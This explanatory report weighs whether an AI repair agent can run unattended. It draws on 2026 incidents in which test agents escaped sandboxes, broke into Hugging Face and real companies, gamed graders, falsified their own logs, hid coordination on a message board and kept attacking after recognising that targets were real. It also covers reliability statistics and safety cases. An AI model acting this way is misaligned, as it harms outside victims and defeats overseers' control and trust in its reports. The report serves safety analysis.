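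A similar dispute followed in March 2026, over outages in Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026) cites press reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before a planned staff meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. People could disagree about whether to count that case as an AI incident.

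### How companies limit their own staff

Large organisations limited what trusted employees could do long before they had AI agents. Under least privilege, a customer service worker at the shop could look up an order but not change a price. An engineer might get wider access for a particular job and lose it when the job ended. Separation of duties divides a dangerous task between people, so that the person who writes a new checkout isn't the person who installs it. Two-person approval lets one engineer do the whole task, but only after a colleague agrees, which gives a second person the chance to catch an honest mistake.

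A change window restricts risky changes to hours when enough staff are at work to reverse them. A freeze, like the one Lemkin wanted, forbids them at all hours. Where a company enforces its freezes, the deployment software blocks the change whether or not the engineer has read the announcement. Logs record who did what, and they are most useful when the people they cover cannot edit them. Vetting starts before the job begins, with checks on identity, references and sometimes criminal records. New engineers then often spend months on small jobs before they get access to anything important.

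An engineer at a large company who repairs a live system alone at night has already passed several tests and still works within limits. The company trusts the engineer with what those limits allow. According to the Financial Times, the Kiro outage happened when a change skipped an approval that Amazon normally requires of its engineers. That requirement suggests Amazon doesn't simply trust people.

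A small business has to rely much more on trust. A shop with one engineer can't separate duties or require a second approver, so its owner depends on that engineer's skill and character. If the owner lets an agent work unattended overnight, the shop may need test copies, deletion delays and tested backups for the first time, though it would have been wise to have them for the engineer too.

### What does not carry over to an agent

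Rules written for staff depend on people working at a human pace. A person usually pauses between commands, which can give them or a colleague time to notice that something is wrong. Railway remarks that agents move faster than people, take more turns and lack their intuition. If an agent takes 500 actions in a night and an engineer would take 50, the agent's error rate per action must be a tenth of the engineer's for it to make the same number of mistakes. Many commands also run too fast for a person to stop, as GitLab's engineer discovered in a second or two. AWS slowed down its tool, which protects against both the speed of agents and the slow reactions of people.

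A person also works in only one place at a time, so when GitLab's engineer confused two servers, other companies' databases were safe. If a model tends to respond to an empty query with a drastic action, every business that uses it has the same weakness, and they could all fail at once for the same reason (a common-cause failure). Fixes can spread just as widely. Replit promised to move existing apps to separate databases automatically, and Railway extended its deletion delay to all customers at once. GitLab's lesson about backups helped other companies only if their engineers read about it and acted on it.

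Legal liability doesn't transfer to the agent either. A claim over the PocketOS incident might have involved the maker of Cursor; Anthropic, which made the model; and Railway, which hosted the data. Each could have blamed another, or blamed PocketOS for leaving a powerful token where an agent could find it.

An agent also has no career to lose. Fear of losing one can deter deliberate wrongdoing, as with the engineer tempted to sell the customer database, but it would have done little to prevent the 2017 accidents. Neither employee intended harm, and fear of dismissal doesn't help a tired person tell two servers apart. A career matters more after the damage is done, because an engineer who falsely says the backups are gone will have to explain it to colleagues the next day. GitLab's decision to leave names out should also make mistakes easier to admit.

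### The runs that nobody reports

None of these accounts gives the number of jobs that the same agents finished without trouble, so readers can't work out how often the agents fail. Three serious failures would be far more worrying in a thousand unattended runs than in a hundred million. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Outsiders can't test that claim, because Amazon's public replies don't include how many changes agents and people each made, how risky those changes were or how many failed.

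Failures also become public for reasons that have little to do with how common they are. Lemkin and Crane, both founders, posted about their own losses. The public learned of the Kiro outage because employees talked to a newspaper, and by Amazon's account no customer had asked about it. The S3 outage was so visible that AWS could hardly have kept quiet. If an agent slowly corrupted a shop's sales figures, there might be no report because nobody would notice.

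Limits that work are just as hard to see. When an agent deletes a database and the owner restores it ten minutes later, there is no outage to write about. Case reports therefore come mostly from places where a limit was missing or failed, and they can't show how often the same limit has worked elsewhere.

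## Incident reports: agents that left their test environments

The agents at Replit and PocketOS did their damage using valid credentials. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under test had taken unauthorised actions against outsiders on the live internet. The tests measured hacking skill, and the testers had turned off some of the public models' safeguards because these would have hidden what the models could do.

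### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, during a test called ExploitGym. In this test, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to build a working attack on it. A successful attack reveals secret text, which the agent submits as proof.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all use an internal package store, which could fetch software from the internet for them. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, OpenAI had to either confine the store or trust it. OpenAI trusted the store, which had flaws nobody knew about.

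The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a message in the package store, asking other agents for a missing file | – |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access |
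| 26–27 June | Took administrator rights over the store and scanned the research network | Staff investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Found the compromise, rebuilt the store and restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | – |
| 10 July | Found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet | – |
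| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | Continued working inside OpenAI's systems | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research machines | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI connected the two incidents, told Hugging Face and announced its role |

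The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They also obtained production credentials, copied four private code repositories and read some private data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also took over someone else's program running at Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack.

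Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

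OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, about 3.5% took part in the attack. But of 533 agents that were already using the message board when the attack began, over 90% joined.

### What the agents wanted

The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the secret text for any task without attacking anything. But after reading the published description of ExploitGym, they concluded that a grader would examine their records and reject an answer obtained the wrong way. They hoped to find details of the grader at Hugging Face. METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing more than one motive per agent. The model tagged 97 as seeking information about the grader and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts.

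OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have submitted the text on the first night and received full marks.

Impossible tasks were a major cause of the incident. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one ((0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47). Agents that worked on a task for longer were also more likely to find the board.

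Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and then took part. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few declined. During the operation, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and another vetoed this as manipulative. In about 1,300 records, METR found no agent that told a human what was going on, and at most six that considered it.

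Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) suggests that the models in both companies' incidents stayed focused on their assigned tests and had no independent goals. That fits the general aim of OpenAI's agents, but some ended their own runs early, giving up any chance of passing, so that other agents could learn how the grader behaved. The test gave them no reason to help one another. OpenAI thinks this behavior came from training in which agents work together on a shared task.

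METR's account is the best outside evidence on the case, but OpenAI chose the period under study, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. The records were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read most of them. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but doubts that it would have noticed a lie.

### Nearly eight weeks of warnings

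An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access about six and a half weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the ExploitGym agents and found them using the package store to exchange messages and move around the network. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken over the store. The responders closed the holes they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. The agents were back on the internet that night. A hacking test is supposed to produce strange activity, which may be why nobody saw an emergency.

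Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that OpenAI did not know about the break-in for a week. OpenAI took nine days from the first intrusion on 11 July to connect the break-in to its own agents. On the sixth day, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer.

The alert that led to the agents being stopped came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. Responders began shutting down the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of a machine outside their container. That delay matters to an owner who plans to sleep through the night and wake only for alarms.

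OpenAI says that its current monitors, in which a model reads the agents' written reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is unsurprising, because the company improved these monitors after studying the incident. An earlier warning would also have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the staff who saw the June alert let the agents carry on. OpenAI addresses this more directly with a new rule for the most serious alerts, under which responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

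### The connection Anthropic didn't know about

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six runs attacked the same organisation, so there were three victims.

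The tests took place with an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected. Claude had been told to break into a computer, and it could find a real one without having to escape from anything.

In the first incident, the invented company that Claude was supposed to attack had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but continued. In two runs, it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

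In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, ran on 15 real systems, and gave Claude a security company's credentials, which it used to gain further access. Claude had reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong, but it then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.

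In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the exercise.

The newest model behaved best, though it stopped only after it had broken in. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents in different circumstances are weak evidence of a trend.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blamed poor operational security, but added that the models had shown motivated reasoning and a reckless willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later description fits the evidence better, because a false statement in the instructions can explain why Claude attacked a real company, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on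 once it knew the company was real.

### A test with the internet on

In July 2026, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test and ran it without the usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. Anthropic suspects the same recklessness here as in its own incidents, but at the end of August it was still analysing the case and planning an independent review by METR.

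In Anthropic's second incident, Mythos 5 judged that publishing malicious code on the real internet would be wrong, then found reasons to go ahead. So an owner can't rely on an agent's answers about right and wrong to predict what it will do halfway through a job.

Anthropic also hadn't established to what extent its models knew that the systems they attacked were real. To find out, it was rerunning the models with specific changes to the test environment and inspecting their internal workings. A model that does harm only when it believes its environment isn't real would be safer to leave unattended on real work than one that knows the systems are real and attacks them anyway.

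Axios reported in July that Anthropic had halted hacking tests that could reach the internet while it reviewed its testing systems. By the end of August the company had resumed its hacking tests under new rules, which keep internet access off by default and require testers to verify this before each test.

### Whether a working sandbox failed

Press coverage left some confusion about whether any properly configured sandbox had failed. Axios corrected its story about Anthropic to clarify that the test environment had been left connected. In eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*, a manager at the security firm ProCircular argues that OpenAI's environment should have been physically separate from the internet, which makes the case sound like a design error.

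| Case | State of the boundary | Did the agent break through it? | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to July 2026 | Working, with an opening for software packages | Yes, using previously unknown flaws | Hugging Face cut off access two days after the first intrusion; OpenAI linked it to its own agents after nine |
| Anthropic, three incidents from April 2026 | Missing, because of a misconfiguration | No, the internet was already open | Anthropic's own review, up to three months later |
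| AISI, July 2026 | Internet deliberately on | No, but it misused the access | AISI reported it on 4 August |

The companies' own documents show that at least one sandbox failed while working as its owner intended. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got through it. On 9 July, the network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, and the agent got around them through the package store. The same day, two agents also broke out of their containers into the virtual machine underneath.

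OpenAI reported the unknown flaws to JFrog, the company that makes the package store, and the two companies reproduced them and checked the repairs together. This supports OpenAI's account, though OpenAI has an interest in blaming unknown flaws because they sound more excusable than carelessness. Carelessness did play a part later, on 19 July, when the agents took over a machine using a kernel flaw that was already public, like the ones in SandboxEscapeBench.

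No working sandbox failed in Anthropic's incidents. The company also searched its recent internal tests and found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox to reach something outside. It did find that it had set up some sandboxes incorrectly and that models had exploited these mistakes, without compromising anything outside.

### Stronger boundaries or better-behaved agents

Most of these failures have ordinary remedies, which makes the incidents look like familiar engineering failures. Anthropic and its partner could have checked whether the internet was off. OpenAI could have blocked the package store's outside connections, given each agent its own credential, and stopped the test in June. Since July, OpenAI has required virtual machines with two independent layers of network control for high-risk work. Hugging Face's part in the incidents also looks familiar, since its users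 had left working credentials on public web pages.

The opposing view is that no boundary can replace an agent that doesn't try to leave. OpenAI rebuilt the package store and closed every hole it knew of, and agents found new ones within two days. Useful work usually requires some opening in the sandbox, which is also Green's argument against relying on the sandbox alone. In AISI's case, the model had permission to use the internet and used it to deceive somebody, so the boundary was irrelevant.

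If each of 1,200 agents independently has a one in 1,000 chance of trying to escape and succeeding, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. If each agent's chance falls to one in 100,000, the overall chance drops to 1.2%. That reduction could come from a sandbox that is a hundred times harder to escape or from agents that try a hundredth as often.

The message board made matters much worse because it effectively joined the separate sandboxes into one. About 1.2 of the 1,200 agents would get out on average without it. But the first agent to find a way out can use the board to tell all the others, so there is a 70% chance that all of them get out.

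Some evidence suggests that developers can change how often agents try to break out. OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, and found that the models' tendency to compromise other systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic trained a model on 80 practice tasks that rewarded cheating, and the model then broke out of simulated sandboxes and attacked simulated companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Another model generated the results of every action in these simulations, so they are less convincing than a test on real computers would be.

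Good intentions would not have been enough either. Mythos 5 correctly judged that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, but published it because it was wrong about where it was running. Disconnecting the network cable would have stopped it whatever it believed. The first view explains Anthropic's three incidents well, and the second explains AISI's. Explaining OpenAI's case takes both, because the package store was a weak point and the agents spent days looking for one.

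### Who had to answer for it

OpenAI accepted in August that the incident should never have happened and that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner. By 5 July, it knew that agents had taken over the package store, so it could have expected another attempt even if nobody could have foreseen which unknown flaw they would use.

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its staff also had to work around the clock to rebuild machines and replace credentials because of a test it had no part in. Anthropic wrote that many factors had contributed to its incidents, but that it was planning its repairs as if it alone were responsible. It also told the affected organisations. The two it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins, so without the review they might never have known whom to hold responsible.

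OpenAI shut down the research model and locked its files away, which prevents further damage but doesn't punish the agents in any ordinary sense. Some agents had already volunteered to end their own runs for the benefit of the group, often because they thought their tasks were hopeless, so the threat of being switched off probably wouldn't have deterred them.

OpenAI did face some consequences. It paused some of its training of new models and moved staff to security work, and its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. Penalties like these could make a company more careful, though OpenAI imposed them on itself.

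### From tests to a production system

The shop's owner shouldn't expect a repair agent to behave like this on one night in 30. OpenAI's agents had been given the task of hacking something. Many had far larger budgets than customers can buy, and they ran without the filters, instructions and reviewing model that come with the public product. OpenAI found that the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. Some firms in VentureBeat's surveys seem to have postponed their plans for autonomy after July in reaction to a case quite unlike their own.

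The conditions that led to the attack are more ordinary. If the checkout is failing because of a fault at the payment company, the agent can't fix it by changing the shop's code. A persistent agent may then start looking outside the checkout. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm beforehand that each task is solvable, but the shop can't do that because it doesn't know what is wrong. The shop can tell the agent to stop and leave a note if the cause lies outside the checkout. OpenAI is training its models to stop in such cases.

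The engineer should also be careful when describing the environment to the agent. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the tester is wrong about the network. Similarly, an engineer who tells the agent that it is working on a test copy needs to be right, because if the database is live, the agent has a reason to treat real orders as fake.

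The morning review also shouldn't depend on records that the agent can change. METR found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified an entry about their own actions. These trials were small and obvious, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic grader rather than a person. Keeping logs on a system the agent can't reach avoids most of this problem.

Somebody else's agent could also attack the shop, as happened to Hugging Face. Hugging Face first noticed the attack because a language model was sorting its security alerts. When its staff asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. Hugging Face finished the work with an open model on its own computers, and it recommends having one ready. Few small shops could manage that, so the owner might do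 better to find out beforehand whom to call.

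## What evidence would justify unattended operation

Incident reports count failures but not successful jobs. Suppose the shop's owner has counted both, and the agent has repaired the checkout on 30 nights without anyone finding damage. That record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks.

### How much a clean record proves

A clean record cannot show that an agent never fails, but it can rule out high failure rates. If the agent has a chance p of doing serious harm on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left standing solves the equation

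(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent runs n times without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Thirty clean nights are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 10%, and 300 clean nights with a rate as high as 1%. If one of the n runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so a long record with a single failure is still evidence of reliability, though weaker.

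The count n should include only runs that somebody has checked. If the morning review would catch only half of all serious failures, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. A company that never checks for leaked data has no evidence about how often its agent leaks it, however many nights the agent has run.

The rule becomes discouraging when a failure would do great harm. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the problem for aircraft software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). The usual target there is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. They concluded that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without a failure should give it only an even chance of running another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of reaching a billion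 would be about one in a million. A feasible amount of testing could justify the aircraft target only if there were already very strong grounds for confidence, such as a simple design.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Showing a failure rate of one in ten billion hours would take more than a century of testing, even with 10,000 copies running at once. Engineers had hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write versions of a program and combining the outputs by vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, multiplying the rates gives a very low chance of joint failure. But this assumes that the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that confirming independence would take as much testing as the engineers were trying to avoid.

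Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. That would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive.

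The shop's engineer has no such record either. An engineer who has made 500 emergency repairs without a disaster has shown only that the disaster rate is probably below 0.6%. The owner's confidence must come largely from what Littlewood and Strigini would call prior grounds. The owner has known other engineers and has a fair idea of what a tired or careless one does. This makes it reasonable to trust a person sooner than an agent with the same record, because nobody has known AI agents for long, and some of what people learn about one model doesn't apply to the next.

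### What a sandbox adds

The length of record the owner needs depends on what a failure would cost, and a sandbox can reduce that cost. Let p now be the chance that the agent does something harmful during a task, and q the chance that the boundary fails to contain it. If the boundary holds, the shop loses d. If it fails, the shop loses D. The average loss per task is

expected loss = p × [(1 − q) × d + q × D]

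Suppose the owner will tolerate an average loss of $1 per repair. An uncontained failure, such as a leak of the whole customer database, would cost $1,000,000, and a contained one, such as a night of double charges, would cost $10,000. Dividing $1 by the amount in the square brackets gives the highest acceptable p, and the 3/n rule then gives the number of clean runs needed to support it. The table also includes a shop that has cut the contained loss to $100 by testing each new checkout on a few customers and automatically restoring the old one if payments go wrong.

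| Boundary | q | d | Average cost of a harmful act | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | $1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Fails 1% of the time | 1% | $10,000 | $19,900 | about 60,000 |
| Perfect | 0% | $10,000 | $10,000 | 30,000 |
| Fails 1% of the time, quick reversal | 1% | $100 | $10,099 | about 30,000 |
| Fails 0.1% of the time, quick reversal | 0.1% | $100 | $1,100 | about 3,300 |
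| Perfect, quick reversal | 0% | $100 | $100 | 300 |

Even a sandbox that fails once in a hundred times reduces the record needed by a factor of 50. Making the sandbox perfect only halves what remains, because most of the remaining harm occurs inside the boundary. The owner would gain far more by improving both the sandbox and the recovery of the checkout. No boundary in the table removes the need for a record, since the agent can always do some harm with the access the repair requires.

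At one repair a night, the shop would need 82 years to complete 30,000 runs. Ten thousand shops using the same agent would complete that many in three nights, so in practice only the company that supplies the agent, or someone with access to its records, could gather the evidence.

Ordinary nights also provide evidence about p but hardly any about q, because an agent doing its work seldom tests the boundary. To support the claim that q is below 1%, about 300 serious attempts to break out would all have to fail. SandboxEscapeBench made five attempts per scenario. The attempts also have to come from an agent at least as capable as the one the shop will use.

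An average loss of $1 can include a small chance of a loss the owner couldn't survive, such as $1,000,000 for a shop worth $200,000. With the sandbox that fails 1% of the time and the highest acceptable p, the chance of a loss that size is about one in two million on each task, or 0.2% over ten years of nightly repairs. Many owners would accept that risk, but it is a different decision from accepting a cost of $1 a night.

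The formula is also easy to misuse when the model changes, because p and q may rise together. A weak agent's blunders hit the boundary only by accident. A capable agent will do some of its harm by working around obstacles, which raises p, and a workaround may get through the boundary, which raises q. OpenAI's agents kept working around obstacles in this way when they came back through the rebuilt package store.

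Suppose a new model doubles p and raises q from 1% to 10%. An owner who noticed only the change in p would expect the average loss to rise from $1 to $2, but it would rise to about $11. The average loss from leaving an agent unattended can rise even if the agent makes fewer mistakes. If the new model did harm half as often as the old one and q still rose to 10%, the loss would be about $2.70.

### When the runs are not independent

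The 3/n rule treats each run as a fresh trial. If the same model repairs the same kind of fault in 100 shops on one night, the hundredth success adds less information than the first. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for this. With n runs in groups of m, and a correlation r between the runs in a group, the record is worth about

n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

independent runs. For 30,000 runs in groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.1, that is about 2,750. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from one in 10,000 to roughly one in 900.

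Separate teams don't guarantee independence either. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of one program without consulting each other, then ran a million tests on them. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Copies of a single AI model have much more in common than those students did, so common-cause failures are more likely. A second copy also makes a poor reviewer for the first, since both may overlook the same thing.

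A model may also recognise a pre-release test and behave better than it would in real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its own evidence.

Agents can also make each other more likely to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that rejected correct code. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report the fault. Among agents running one of the OpenAI models, 7% cheated when they worked alone, compared with 94% after they saw that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result.

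Vaid connected agents in networks of 256 to see how far a single cheat could spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Each network had 191 members, not counting the planted agents. An owner who took 2% as the failure rate and assumed that agents fail independently would expect about four of them to cheat, but 30% is about 57.

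Catching cheats didn't stop cheating from spreading. In another of the experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one comparison, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings.

The effect varies widely with the model and the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated. Every task was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages don't predict what would happen among repair agents.

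Evidence from less controlled settings is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so they may have been more open to persuasion than the average agent. The technology site tbreak describes a group of 100 mathematical agents in which one agent found a way to get fake proofs accepted. The group had solved 37 problems honestly, and fake proofs then cleared the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, some by auditing the fakes or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop it.

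An agent's record from working alone therefore doesn't carry over to a team. If the shop adds a support agent whose reports the repair agent reads, the owner should count the pair as a new system and start again from n = 0.

### Two records that earned more freedom

Aviation regulators faced a similar question about aircraft with two engines. If one engine stops over the ocean, the other has to last until the aircraft lands. From 1953, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport at single-engine speed. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing 120 minutes under a scheme known as ETOPS, and in 1988 it allowed 180.

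Each extension depended on how often engines stopped in flight. For 120 minutes, the target was no more than about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, and for 180 minutes it was 0.02. Rules the FAA adopted in 2007 allow longer diversions at a rate of 0.01. Each approval covers a specific combination of aircraft and engine, and each airline also needs its own permission. Under the early rules, an airline normally had to spend a year flying at 120 minutes before it could move to 180. The Airbus A350 now has the longest approval, at 370 minutes.

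The scheme works because engine shutdowns are common enough to measure and usually don't hurt anyone, so regulators didn't have to wait for crashes to judge the risk. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, a twin-engine aircraft on an eight-hour flight has about a 0.03% chance of losing an engine. The chance that the other engine then fails during a three-hour diversion is about 0.006%. If the failures are independent, both happen on about one flight in 50 million.

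Shared causes would invalidate that calculation. If one shutdown in 100 had a cause that also stopped the other engine, the aircraft would lose both on about one flight in 300,000. In 1983, mechanics left the oil seals off all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet flying from Miami to the Bahamas. All three engines stopped, and the crew restarted one just in time to land. ETOPS rules now limit when the same mechanic can do the same work on both engines during one visit. The shop could apply the same idea by having a different model check the repair.

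A long service record isn't always necessary. When the Boeing 777 entered service in 1995, it was already approved to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, based on its design and an unusually demanding test programme. However, Boeing had years of experience with twin-engine jets, and the same laws of physics govern every version of a turbine.

Driverless cars are a more recent example. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, tested its cars with a person at the wheel before regulators allowed it to remove the person. California allowed it to test empty cars on public roads in 2018 and to charge for rides throughout San Francisco at any hour in 2023. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported that, over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 79% fewer crashes causing any injury and 85% fewer causing a serious injury than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's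 figures to September 2025 covered 127 million miles and showed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

That is less than half of the 275 million miles Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, but crashes with injuries are far more frequent, so good evidence about them accumulates much sooner. The company produced the comparison itself, but federal rules require it to report crashes, and a crash usually involves someone else who will notice.

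Like copies of an AI agent, driverless cars that run the same software share its faults. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A human driver might make that mistake, but a whole city's drivers would not all make it on the same day. In October 2023 California suspended the driverless licence of Waymo's rival Cruise after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. The state also accused Cruise of misrepresenting what had happened.

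An agent with a good record could gain more freedom in the same gradual way. The shop might first let it write repairs for the engineer to install, then let it install them for 1% of customers, and later for everyone. But an agent's failures are easier to miss than a car crash or an engine failure, and its work may vary more from night to night than driving does from one mile to the next on the same street. This approach would work best for narrow jobs with a visible result, such as renewing security certificates. The approval should also name the model, the sandbox and the credentials, and lapse if any of them changes, just as an ETOPS approval doesn't cover a different engine.

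### Safety cases

Industries that can't show by testing that a risk is acceptable often rely on a safety case. This is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, with evidence for each step. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

Safety cases have failed badly when people wrote them to support a conclusion they already held. In 2006 a British military aircraft, the Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork.

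Joshua Clymer and colleagues adapted the idea to AI in *Safety Cases* (2024), which distinguishes four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model can't cause a disaster, that controls would stop it, that it wouldn't try even though it could, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. The first argument would be weak for the shop, because an agent that can repair the checkout can also break it. The owner would need to combine controls with evidence of good behaviour.

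Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments of this kind about its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. By August 2026 Anthropic rated the corresponding risk as low. The argument in its *Risk Report* has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer didn't intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from less pervasive problems.

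In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the best guess of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. They accepted this mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or to Anthropic's success in training the models to behave. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

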